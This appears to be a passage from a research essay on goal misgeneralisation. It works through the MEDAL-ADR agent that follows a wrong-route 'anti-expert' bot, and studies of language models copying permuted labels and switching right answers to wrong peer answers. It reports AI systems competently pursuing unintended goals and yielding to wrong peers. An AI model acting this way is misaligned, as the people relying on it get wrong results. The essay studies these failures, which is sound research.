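- The random bot behaves at random.

For each kind, they ran 100 random seeds and reported the agent's average score with a bootstrapped 95% interval. To compute the interval, they drew 100 scores from the 100 observed ones, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. They repeated this many times and took the range that covers the middle 95% of the averages.

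The agent's inputs still included the reward from its previous step, so it could see every lost point. But its memory resets each episode, so it could learn that a bot was unreliable only from what happened in that episode.

### A route that is wrong at every step

Suppose the right order for visiting the spheres is A, B, C, D, E and back to A, in either direction. If you draw the spheres as the corners of a pentagon in that order, the right route follows the edges. A bot that follows the star inside the pentagon (A, C, E, B, D and back to A) is wrong at every step.

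An agent that follows this bot earns a point at A, because the first sphere always earns one, and loses a point at C. The game then treats C as a new starting point, so going to either B or D next would earn a point. The bot goes to E instead, so the agent loses another point.

Shah and colleagues specify only that the anti-expert always picks a wrong next sphere, so their bot may not have followed the whole star. A bot that shuttled between A and C would also be wrong every time. The two routes give the agent different amounts of information, so anyone repeating the test should choose one and report it. An agent that treated the bot as always wrong could work out the right order by watching it follow the star, because only one of the twelve possible orders avoids every step of the star. Watching it shuttle between A and C would show only that A and C aren't neighbours.

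Shah and colleagues also say they would have liked the agent to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, lose a point at the second, and then explore by itself. Exploring would soon have helped. At C, the agent has three spheres it hasn't tried, and two of them are right. Trying one at random therefore gains a third of a point on average, while following the anti-expert loses a whole point. The penalty at C also rules out half of the twelve possible orders, since any two spheres are neighbours in six of them.

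### The result

The agent kept following the anti-expert instead of switching to exploring, and it scored far below a random policy. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, presumably because it seldom reaches more than one sphere. With the expert, the same agent that followed the anti-expert typically visits the spheres correctly on the first attempt.

The rules of the game allow a rough estimate of how much an agent can lose by following an anti-expert. In flat worlds of this size, the scripted bot averages 23.5 points for the full cycle, so it enters 23 or 24 spheres per episode. An agent that followed an anti-expert to as many spheres would gain one point and lose about 22.5.

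For comparison, imagine a bot that walks with equal purpose but chooses each next sphere at random from the other four. After a wrong choice, two of the four are right, because the agent may set off in either direction. After a right choice, only one is. If q is the long-run share of right choices, then

q = ¼q + ½(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.4. Such a bot is right 40% of the time and wrong 60% of the time, so an agent that follows it loses 0.2 points per sphere on average.

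| Bot that the agent follows | Right choices after the first sphere | Points per sphere after the first | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | +1 | 23.5 |
| Bot choosing spheres at random | 40% | −0.2 | −3.5 |
| Anti-expert | 0% | −1 | −21.5 |

These estimates are for flat ground and perfect following. Obstacles slow both the bot and the agent, so the real scores are probably less extreme.

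The middle row helps interpret a bad score. An agent that ignores the bot and picks spheres blindly is still right about two times in five. An agent can be wrong nearly every time only if its choices depend in some way on the right order, and the anti-expert is the only thing in the environment whose movements depend on that order from the start. A score close to the bottom row is therefore good evidence that the agent is following the anti-expert, even if nobody has watched the episodes, but a score of around −3 would be ambiguous.

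### When the agent sees the world upside down

A low score in an unfamiliar situation could also mean that the agent has stopped working. To show what that looks like, Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's observations vertically. Since the agent's laser beams point in all directions, the ground presumably appeared overhead. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and didn't seem to do anything coherent.

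This is a capability failure. With the anti-expert, by contrast, the agent still got past obstacles, kept up with a moving bot and entered one sphere after another. It used the same skills that the right route would have required, but went to the wrong spheres.

The competent agent also does worse, because it can walk and jump and so keeps collecting penalties until the episode ends, while an agent stuck in one place stops collecting them.

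The flip illustrates a breakdown but doesn't explain why the agent follows the anti-expert. It changes nearly everything the agent senses, including where the bot appears to be, whereas the anti-expert changes only where the bot goes. The agent's behaviour alongside the anti-expert is enough to show that it remained competent, even without the flip.

### A bot that turns wrong halfway

The agent's developers had already seen it follow a bot to the wrong spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* plots the agent's path in four episodes, each with a different pattern of help from the bot.

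| First 900 steps | Remaining steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | No bot | Failed to solve the task |
| Bot takes a right route | Bot takes a wrong route | Followed the bot throughout |
| Bot takes a right route | No bot | Repeated the right route |
| Bot takes a wrong route | No bot | Repeated the wrong route |

In both the second and third episodes, the agent starts by following a reliable bot and collecting points. When the bot then disappears, the agent continues along the right route, so it can remember a route that works. When the bot instead stays and starts taking a wrong route, the agent follows it. Here, the bot's current movements seem to override both the agent's memory of a rewarded route and the penalties it is receiving.

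In one respect, this is easier for the agent than meeting a bot that is wrong from the beginning. An agent that starts with an anti-expert has to find a better route, whereas one that has spent 900 steps with a good bot only has to keep doing what it was doing. But by then the bot has built up a good record in that episode, which might be a reason to keep trusting it for a while.

In the last episode, the agent keeps taking the wrong route with no one left to follow, so removing the bad demonstrator doesn't end the damage. The test by Shah and colleagues couldn't show this because their bot was present throughout.

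Each row of the table describes a single episode, so it shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often. The later test, with 100 seeds per bot, provides better evidence of frequency, though only for a bot that is wrong throughout. The original team treated the last episode as a safety limitation of their agent and described it as a case of "objective misgeneralisation", an earlier name for goal misgeneralisation.

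### Why coping with noise doesn't help

The same agent copes well with a clumsy expert. The original team added random noise to the expert bot's movements in flat, empty worlds with five spheres. The bot was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the last 900. The team divided the agent's score for the whole episode by a noiseless bot's score over 900 steps. An agent that follows the bot perfectly but remembers nothing once it disappears scores 1, and one that also remembers perfectly scores 2.

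The agent could work out the route and remember it with up to 30% noise. At 50%, it could still follow the bot while the bot was present. Beyond that level, the bot's behaviour became useless as a guide. This is an impressive result because the agent had never met a noisy bot in training, but it may not mean that the agent can handle unreliable demonstrators in general.

But errors tend to cancel out only when they are random. Suppose a bot leaves sphere A ten times, going to the right sphere seven times and once to each of the three others (the numbers are invented). An observer who goes with the majority picks the right sphere. If an anti-expert instead goes to the same wrong sphere all ten times, the same observer picks the wrong sphere, and with more confidence, since all ten observations agree. Being good at filtering out noise doesn't help here and may make matters worse.

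To notice a consistent error, an agent needs evidence from a source other than the demonstrator. In this game, that source is the agent's own reward. The noise experiment gives the agent little reason to use it, because a bot that moves erratically still reaches the correct sphere, and an agent that follows it there gets a point.

The noise also affected how the bot moved, and only indirectly which spheres it reached. Between the staggering expert and the perfect anti-expert lies a range of bots that walk normally but choose the wrong sphere some of the time. If a bot is right with probability q at each step, an agent that follows it gains on average

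q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

points per sphere. This is positive when q is above one half, so an agent that cannot find a better route should follow a bot that is right 80% of the time and leave one that is right 20% of the time. Running the test at several values of q would show whether the agent ever starts to leave the bot, and at what point.

### One agent in unusually large worlds

The 100 seeds vary the test episodes, but they all test the same agent. The interval around its average score therefore reflects differences between episodes, not between agents. An agent trained the same way from a different random start, or one with a different network or training method, might follow the anti-expert more or less faithfully.

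The worlds were also larger than those the agent had trained in. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the analysed version had trained in worlds of 20 to 26 metres, so a test world had at least 50% more area. The agent followed the expert successfully in worlds of the same size as the test worlds, which partly addresses this concern. But size may hinder the intended behaviour more than it hinders following. When the terrain and the obstacles were both well beyond the training range, the original team found that the agent could follow almost perfectly but could no longer remember the route. An agent that explores has to remember which choices lost it points, and longer walks between spheres make that harder. Repeating the test in worlds of 20 to 26 metres would remove this doubt.

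The extra training objective, predicting the bot's position, is another reason for caution. The team gave it ten times the weight of the RL objective after finding that agents trained with a higher weight paid more attention to the expert. An agent trained with a lower weight might leave a bad bot more readily, but the weight can't be zero, because agents trained without the objective ignored the expert.

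When the agent repeated a wrong route after the bot left, it may have remembered either the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. Moving the spheres when the bot leaves would show which, as it would for right routes. This uncertainty doesn't affect the main test, because the agent always had a bot in front of it there.

### An example that nobody designed

Researchers often build small games to produce goal misgeneralisation, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their own examples for this purpose. But in the anti-expert case, no one had adjusted the game to make the agent follow bad demonstrators. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say that they didn't design the behaviour and that it came out of earlier work on cultural transmission. They learned of it from Edward Hughes, one of the researchers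 who built the agent.

This makes the example stronger evidence that the fault can arise in an ordinary research project that aimed to build a useful agent. It is much weaker evidence of how common the fault is, because Shah and colleagues were looking for examples of goal misgeneralisation, and agents that coped well with bad demonstrators would not have qualified. They suggest a more systematic approach of varying, in tests, the features that stayed constant in training and counting how many produce the fault. For MEDAL-ADR, one such feature was that a visible bot was always right.

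### A checklist for reversing a cue

The same kind of test works for other agents and other misleading cues, as long as the tester can make the cue point the wrong way.

- Keep the agent's skills usable. Stay within the range of worlds, speeds and obstacles that it met in training, and first confirm that it still does well there when the cue is reliable.
- Reverse only the cue. The anti-expert should look and move exactly like the expert and differ only in which sphere it chooses. Use the same set of worlds for every bot, so that differences in score can't come from easier or harder terrain.
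- Include a random partner and no partner. The random partner should choose its spheres at random but walk to them as purposefully as the expert does. The episodes without a partner show what the agent achieves alone, and so how much the anti-expert costs it.
- Leave the corrective signal visible, in the form the agent received it in training. If the agent can't see that it is losing points, continuing to follow may be the best it can do.
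- Record what the agent follows as well as what it scores. For MEDAL-ADR, that means counting how often it enters the sphere that the bot has just entered, both before and after its first penalty.

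## Why the agent keeps following, and whether that is a wrong goal

MEDAL-ADR kept following the anti-expert even though it could see each point it lost. Shah and colleagues say the agent could, in principle, easily have realised it was visiting the wrong places. Under the game's rules, three penalties are even enough to work out the entire order.

### Three penalties give away the order

Suppose again that the right order is A, B, C, D, E and back to A, in either direction, and that the anti-expert goes A, C, E, B. Shah and colleagues don't work through this case, but the scoring rules are enough to work it out. The agent gains a point at A and loses one at each of the next three spheres. Each penalty shows that two particular spheres aren't neighbours.

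| Move | What the penalty shows | Possible orders left |
|---|---|---|
| Start at A | No penalty | 12 |
| A to C | A and C aren't neighbours | 6 |
| C to E | C and E aren't neighbours | 2 |
| E to B | E and B aren't neighbours | 1 |

The first penalty rules out six of the twelve orders. After the second, C's neighbours can only be B and D, which leaves two circular orders, A-B-C-D-E and E-B-C-D-A. The third penalty rules out E-B-C-D-A, because E and B are neighbours in it.

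The agent is then at B with a score of −2, and it could know that A and C are both right. On flat ground, it could still finish with about 17.5 points, compared with the earlier estimates of 23.5 for following an expert and −21.5 for following the anti-expert to the end. A guide that is wrong at every step is nearly as informative as one that is right, as long as it doesn't keep making the same mistake.

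To make this inference, the agent has to remember which moves lost it points and combine them. It doesn't have to suspect the bot, because it would learn just as much from the same three penalties if it had walked that route alone.

### How far each penalty should lower trust

The agent could also learn from the penalties that the bot isn't worth following. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the bot is an anti-expert after a penalty:

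P(anti-expert | penalty) = P(penalty | anti-expert) × P(anti-expert) / P(penalty)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bot in 1,000 is an anti-expert. An agent that follows an anti-expert always loses a point. One that follows a true expert loses a point 1% of the time, perhaps because it brushes against a wrong sphere on the way. After one penalty, the probability of an anti-expert is

(1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

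For the next penalty, 0.09 takes the place of 0.001, and the probability rises to 91%. A third penalty raises it to 99.9%.

An agent with these beliefs should keep following the bot after the first penalty and leave after the second. If t is the probability that the bot is an anti-expert, following it for one more step is worth about 1 − 2t points, which is 0.82 after one penalty and −0.82 after two. Trying one of the three untested spheres at random gains a third of a point on average. Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to leave after the first penalty. Based on the value of the next step alone, that makes sense only if more than about one bot in 200 is an anti-expert.

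If the prior probability is zero, the top of the fraction stays zero however many penalties the agent receives. The agent would treat twenty penalties in a row as twenty separate accidents and go on following.

A prior of zero that the bot is wrong fits MEDAL-ADR's training, where a visible bot always took a right route. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls the agent's copying of wrong routes unsurprising, because the agent had only encountered near-perfect experts. The paper also suggests that RL training can be thought of as giving the network an approximately Bayes-optimal way of learning from the expert. If so, that method is optimal for the training worlds, where no episode rewarded the agent for distrusting a bot.

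In training, a penalty may even have been a reason to follow the bot more closely, because an agent that lost a point while the bot was visible had probably strayed from the bot's route. An agent that learned this response would also follow an anti-expert more closely after a penalty, even though following it caused the penalty. A tester could check for this by measuring the agent's distance from the bot before and after each penalty.

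The network need not compute anything like Bayes' rule or store an explicit prior, and it might react to repeated penalties in some way that training neither rewarded nor discouraged. For example, it coped with noisy experts despite never encountering one in training. The calculation explains why there was no reason to expect distrust, but it doesn't rule out another training run producing some by chance.

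Keeping track of whom to trust may also have a cost. In *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023) rate what a learner stores about other agents by

(1 − λ) × expected reward − λ × amount of information stored

where λ sets how much storage matters. In their simulations, copying brought more reward when the copied agent's preferences resembled the learner's and when it acted on them consistently. Information about such differences is then worth storing, at least if λ is small. But if every guide is equally reliable, a record of reliability adds nothing to the reward, and any cost at all makes it a bad bargain. MEDAL-ADR's training did not charge it for memory in this way, but its 512 memory units had to hold the route as well as anything it knew about the bot.

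### How people choose whom to copy

People are more selective. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 adults in the UK collected coloured gems in a simple online grid game. Each participant had one of two sets of gem values, which determined how many points each colour earned. Before playing a level, participants watched simulated agents play it. One agent chose gems as if it had the participant's own values, and another as if it had the other set.

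Participants could observe these preferences for two levels before the researchers began to withhold information. The researchers then recorded which agent's path each participant's path resembled more. Someone choosing at random would match the like-minded agent half the time.

| What participants lacked | Matched the like-minded agent |
|---|---|
| The positions of the gems | 63 of 72, in both levels |
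| The values of the gems, which were all new | 50 of 72, then 55 of 72 |
| The values of new gems, with only new agents to copy | 52 of 78, then 41 of 78 |

The last row shows a harder test, which a separate group took. These participants had never been able to compare the new agents' choices with their own preferences and had only seen which earlier agent each new one resembled. Even so, two thirds copied the right one at first. The final result, 41 of 78, is indistinguishable from chance, and the researchers suspect that some participants were curious about the gem they had passed over. The data are also noisy, since 53 participants mentioned choosing at random when asked to explain their choices, and they scored lower than the rest.

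In one respect, this game was easier than meeting an anti-expert. Participants saw evidence about the agents before they had to rely on them, and they always had a better agent to copy, so they never had to abandon their only guide. A closer parallel is a 2014 experiment by Diaconescu and others, described by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, in which an adviser had a motive either to help participants or to mislead them. Participants followed the advice to the extent that they believed the adviser wanted to help.

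Adults in such experiments have spent their lives among people whose aims differ from theirs, while every guide MEDAL-ADR had met was going where the agent should go. The difference between them may therefore come from experience rather than from a limit on what RL can learn. People don't always choose well whom to copy, either. Taylor-Davies and colleagues also cite evidence that children prefer to copy adults over other children, even when the other children know more about the task and age is therefore a misleading cue.

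### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

So far, "goal misgeneralisation" has meant competent pursuit of an unintended goal. Whether following the anti-expert qualifies depends on what counts as competence and what counts as a goal, and the two papers that established the term define these differently.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. On one, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R. On the other, it comes from a "device", a policy d that follows a fixed rule and pursues nothing. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so they take a weighted sum over each kind:

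p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone has seen the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is larger on average than p_device.

They tested the method on a small grid, using paths they had generated themselves. When the path imitated a policy that walks to where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere. The method can thus distinguish a wrong goal from a capability failure in a case where the answer is already known.

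Nobody seems to have done this for MEDAL-ADR, but a rough version is easy. Suppose the agent chooses a sphere 20 times, and each time it enters the one the bot has just entered. If its goal is to copy the bot, and it manages this 95% of the time, the probability of such a run is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If it picks one of the four other spheres at random each time, the probability is about one in a trillion, so the goal explains the run far better than random choice does.

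However, "walk to wherever the bot went" could also be a device. If that rule has the same weight among the devices as the goal of copying has among the goals, the two explain the run equally well, and the result depends on the choice of weights. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to define, that the sums quickly become too large to compute, and that situations with several agents don't fit naturally into the framework. The framework makes the intuition precise but can't settle a disputed case like this one.

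Shah and colleagues use a definition that applies outside RL as well. It has two parts:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if quick tuning can get it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean a better prompt or a little further training.
- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behaviour as doing that task well, without any tuning.

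Goal misgeneralisation then requires that, in the new setting, a model is capable of the intended goal, behaves inconsistently with it, and behaves consistently with some other goal. Shah and colleagues call the definition of capability provisional, and say that a model can meet these conditions without representing a goal internally or "desiring" anything.

Their flight-booking assistant, which had learned the weights [1, −5, 2] for cost, stops and night flying, illustrates the test of capability. If quick tuning means resetting these three weights, the assistant is capable of choosing the flights Alice wants, because [−1, −5, −3] would make it do so. It isn't capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because no setting of the three weights expresses that goal.

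Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the agent to be capable of the intended goal. The anti-expert case therefore meets it, at least with sensible weights, because MEDAL-ADR behaved purposefully while earning a very low score. The case meets Shah and colleagues' definition only if the agent could also have visited the spheres in the right order.

### Perhaps the agent had nothing better to do

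The agent could not solve the five-sphere game alone, so perhaps it followed the anti-expert because it had no other skill to use. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure. They list moving through the environment and imitating another agent among the agent's capabilities, but not finding the order of the spheres by trial and error. For Monster Gridworld, they do list collecting apples, which is what the agent should have been doing.

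Another result strengthens the objection. On flat ground with only four spheres, MEDAL-ADR's cultural transmission metric was 0.85. Since the metric subtracts what the agent scores alone, its solo score was at most 15% of the expert's, provided it never outscored the expert. The agent apparently couldn't find the order on its own, even in a game where a careful agent makes at most one mistake.

An agent with the missing skill would lose few points. With five spheres, an agent that remembers every result and never repeats a choice it has ruled out can find the order on its own with at most three penalties, and fewer than two on average. The skill is difficult because the agent must remember results over long walks between spheres and be willing to risk a point for information.

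One reply is that quick tuning might bring the skill out. Shah and colleagues don't report trying this, but Ndousse and colleagues report indirect evidence for it. One of their agents, which had learned beside experts, did well alone after mostly solo retraining, whereas learning alone from scratch had failed. But their task had three tiles on a small grid, and MEDAL-ADR may be further from having the skill.

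A related reply is that an agent with much the same design learned to find the order in easier training with four spheres. The training method can therefore produce the skill, but MEDAL-ADR may still lack it because its developers designed its training to keep the skill from appearing.

A third reply is that the agent could have done better without the skill, just by ceasing to follow. The table compares four ways of behaving beside an anti-expert, again for flat ground and about 23.5 spheres per episode.

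| What the agent does | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Follows the anti-expert throughout | −21.5 |
| Leaves after the first penalty and picks spheres at random | −4 |
| Leaves after the first penalty and enters no more spheres | 0 |
| Follows for three penalties, then takes the only order left | 17.5 |

The best and worst scores are 39 points apart. Standing still would recover 21.5 of those points without any knowledge of the order. The missing skill explains why the agent didn't reach 17.5, but not why it fell so far below zero.

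This is a good reply to the claim that the agent did its best. It is a weaker reply to the objection as the definition frames it, because an agent that stands still isn't visiting spheres in the right order either. The intended goal could be restated as "don't keep entering spheres that reduce the score", which MEDAL-ADR is surely capable of. A defender of the objection might answer that connecting a penalty with the bot is also a skill, and that the agent lacks it. But if every failure to respond to evidence counted as a missing skill, no behaviour would ever count as pursuing a wrong goal.

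The best reply comes from the episode in which the bot started going the wrong way halfway through. By then, the agent no longer needed to find the order, because it could repeat the right route from memory, as it did in the episode where the bot disappeared. It was therefore capable of the intended behaviour without any tuning, yet it followed the bot. This fits all three of Shah and colleagues' conditions, though only in single episodes. It's also possible that the bot's presence interferes with the agent's memory, since the agent had little use for memory in training while the bot was visible.

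A further experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train a copy of MEDAL-ADR on solo episodes until it can find the order alone, without ever showing it an anti-expert, and then repeat the anti-expert test. If the copy still follows the anti-expert, a missing skill can't be the reason. If it leaves, the original probably followed because it couldn't find the order alone, although the solo training might also have weakened the copy's habit of following.

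Until somebody does this, the main test, in which the bot is wrong from the beginning, doesn't fully meet the definition in the paper that made it famous. The agent skilfully pursued something other than the intended goal, but nobody has shown that it could have achieved the intended one. The switched-bot episode comes closer, and repeating it over a hundred seeds would be an easy way to strengthen the case.

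### Wrong goal or wrong belief

Some critics object to the word "goal" itself. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal, only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. They don't discuss MEDAL-ADR, but several of their arguments apply to it.

One question is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, MEDAL-ADR's goal might be to stay near the bot, to enter the spheres that the bot enters, or to repeat the bot's route. The existing tests narrow this down a little. The agent carries on round the spheres after the bot disappears, so staying near the bot can't be its whole goal.

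Another argument is that behavioural measures can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and one wandering at random do equally well, so we can't tell them apart by their success. The anti-expert test is better in this respect, because following, standing still and exploring earn different scores. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a more general method, by Everitt and others, which measures an agent's skills in controlled tests, works out the best it could do with those skills, and compares its behaviour with that. The table of four scores is a crude version of this method.

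Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that agents who react to each other are very hard to model. Two mice competing for the same cheese must each guess what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is less of a problem here, because the bot follows a script and doesn't react to the agent. It would matter if the guide were a person who adjusted to being followed.

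Under the trust calculation, an agent that wants only points but has a prior of zero for anti-experts behaves exactly like one that wants to copy the bot. Observers therefore can't tell from the anti-expert test whether an agent has a wrong goal or has the right goal and a false belief. This is one case of a more general limit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bellot and others that gaps between an agent's internal model of the world and the real one restrict what an observer can infer about its goals.

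The word "goal" can be defended even if most of this is right. Shah and colleagues define a goal by what an agent's behaviour is consistent with in a particular setting, and they allow several goals to fit the same behaviour. Saying that the agent's goal is to copy the bot then predicts that it will follow the bot anywhere, over bumps and past obstacles, whatever the consequences. That prediction was right for the anti-expert, while no comparable prediction worked for the agent with upside-down observations, so the word marks a real difference in behaviour. It becomes misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the agent prefers wrong spheres or doesn't care about points, because neither test supports those claims.

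For a tester, it often doesn't matter which description is right. The believer and the copier go to the same wrong spheres, and neither met an unreliable guide in training. The difference would matter if the agent were told that the bot is unreliable, which should change a believer's behaviour but not a copier's. A language model can read such a message, though MEDAL-ADR can't.

Arghal and colleagues studied a language model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to reach a goal square in a small grid. They let it see the whole grid, partly because such models do badly with a partial view, which makes it hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of purpose. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%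 of them, and 75% of its wasted moves led towards the key.

A missing skill is not a plausible explanation here, since the agent nearly always got where it was going. But the agent was only weakly drawn to the key. Rajcic and Søgaard say that questions like whether to call this a second goal or a distraction have no objective answer, so the rates are more useful than the label.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small networks trained to predict a particular fact from the model's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Researchers can therefore judge a move against what the model appears to represent as well as against the real grid, and a move that looks senseless on the real grid may be reasonable on the model's map.

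The same approach could help with MEDAL-ADR. Its developers probed its memory for the presence of the expert, but not for the expert's reliability or the right order of the spheres. If a probe could read the right route from the agent's memory while the agent was following a bot the wrong way, that would be evidence against a missing skill, because the agent would have had the information and not acted on it. If the route vanished from memory as soon as the bot turned wrong, the fault would lie in what the agent remembers. The probe would need a follow-up, because the policy does not always use the information that a probe can read. Researchers could alter the stored route, once with the bot present and once without, and watch whether the agent changes course. This would show whether the bot's presence stops the agent from using the stored route.

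## Wrong demonstrations given to language models

Language models are first trained by a form of behavioural cloning. They learn to predict each next piece of text from the text before it, by minimising the same average negative log-likelihood. The experts are the people who wrote the text, and a writer who has made mistakes tends to make more. Careless code, for example, usually continues carelessly, so a model that predicts it well has to continue the errors too. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) mentions evidence that a coding model is more likely to write insecure code after a programmer shows it some.

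The same tendency lets people teach a model a task without training it, which is called in-context learning. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern on a new case. Because the model's weights stay fixed, this resembles the way MEDAL-ADR copies the bot within an episode, with the examples in the bot's place.

### A question about the number 6

An early experiment by Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and asks the user for any values it needs. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. Given q + f, for instance, the computer asks for q, then f, and then gives the sum.

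The researchers tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Every example had two unknowns, but Gopher also handled expressions with one or three. When there were none, it still produced a question. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", and after the user replied that 6 was 6, it output 8.

At least three rules fit all ten examples:

- Ask two questions, then answer.
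- Ask for each unknown, then answer.
- Ask for each unknown, but always ask at least one question before answering.

Gopher's behaviour with one and three unknowns rules out the first possibility, and "What's 6?" rules out the second. The computer's first reply was a question in every example, and Gopher had apparently learned that pattern.

A missing skill is a poor explanation for Gopher's behavior, though it was a plausible one for MEDAL-ADR. Gopher made arithmetic mistakes in some other dialogues, but it added 6 and 2 correctly after asking its question. The instructions also allowed for expressions with no unknowns, so the prompt as a whole didn't define the task as asking a question first. The examples were all correct, like the expert bot's routes in training.

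### Forty wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues tested language models on 14 text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt. The labels were correct in one version and consistently permuted in another, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative" and vice versa.

The experiments covered eleven models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. GPT-J, which has 6 billion, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the rate at which it chose the specific wrong label the permutation assigned doubled over the 40 examples, so it was copying the errors and not just getting confused.

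The researchers then looked at how the wrong answer arose inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and a final step normally turns the last layer's output into a prediction. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's output to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples up to about layer 13, then diverged sharply on nearly every task. Stopping after layer 16 raised accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct ones.

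Much of the damage came from a few attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier in the text. Some heads in the model's later layers attended to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and made the model more likely to repeat them. The researchers chose the five strongest of these heads on a toy task and switched them off. This closed an average of 38.9% of the performance gap between right and wrong examples on the 14 real tasks, while switching off five random heads barely helped.

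So GPT-J had information about the right answer partway through its computation, and later processing overrode it. The recovery was only partial, since 47.7% is still far below what the model achieved with correct examples.

It's less clear that GPT-J did anything wrong. A user who labels forty sentences backwards may have made a mistake or may want the labels reversed. If the user wants them reversed, copying the pattern is correct, and scoring the answers by the labels' ordinary meanings marks correct answers as wrong.

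To test whether the model was simply learning a new code, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no prior connection to the task. When the examples were wrong, the earlier layers no longer beat chance as they had with the real words. So the ordinary meanings of the labels affected the processing, but this doesn't show which meanings the user intended.

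Compared with correct labels, GPT-J lost 12 points of accuracy when half of the 40 labels in the prompt were wrong, 15 when the labels were random, and 28 when they were permuted. The half-wrong and random labels don't define a consistent alternative task, so following the prompt can't explain those two losses, though noise in the examples might.

### Outvoted by four peers

More recent studies have replaced the examples with answers from other models. The model being tested then has to answer a question correctly, so there is little doubt about what the user wants.

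In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each question alone, then again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The table gives the percentage of initially right answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, GPQA has hard science questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions without answer options.

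| Peers in Hussain and Nielbo | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who claim to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the initially right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also looked at only the answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. With four wrong peers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

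Models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, one model gave up 1.8% of its right answers and another 83.7%. More accurate models gave up fewer, but size made no difference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) did find that size mattered, perhaps because it included smaller models. Facing seven peers with no ally among them, models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, and those of 27 billion or more 7.1%. With two allies, the small models still conformed 25.2% of the time, but with four, a majority of the peers, the rate fell to 3.5%, as if they were following the majority.

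It can be sensible for a model to adopt the answer most of its peers give. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions, its peers are equally good, and everyone's mistakes are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. Each answer is then 12-to-1 evidence for the option it names over any other (0.80 against 0.20/3). If one peer disagrees with the model, their two options are equally likely to be right. If four peers agree on a different option, the odds favour their option over the model's by 12⁴ to 12, or 1,728 to 1.

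Real models learn from much the same text and share many mistakes, so the true odds would be lower. But the peers in this experiment had no track record, so a model could not know whether they deserved this much weight. The rates in the table therefore can't distinguish poor judgement from reasonable deference, especially on SimpleQA, where a model can hardly check its own answer.

A better sign of judgement is whether a model yields more readily to peers who are right than to peers who are wrong. Hussain and Nielbo also had four peers agree on the correct answer after a model had made a mistake. Prompts that helped models resist wrong peers also made them reject right ones. On MMLU, the strongest published method reduced how often models abandoned right answers by 7.9 points, but it also reduced how often they accepted corrections by 15.3 points. The only method that improved both was asking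 the model to work through the question first, and it did so only on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) similarly found that peer agreement misled four open-weight models much more easily than it corrected them. Labelling a peer as an authority made the models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

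### Hints from a dog and a liar

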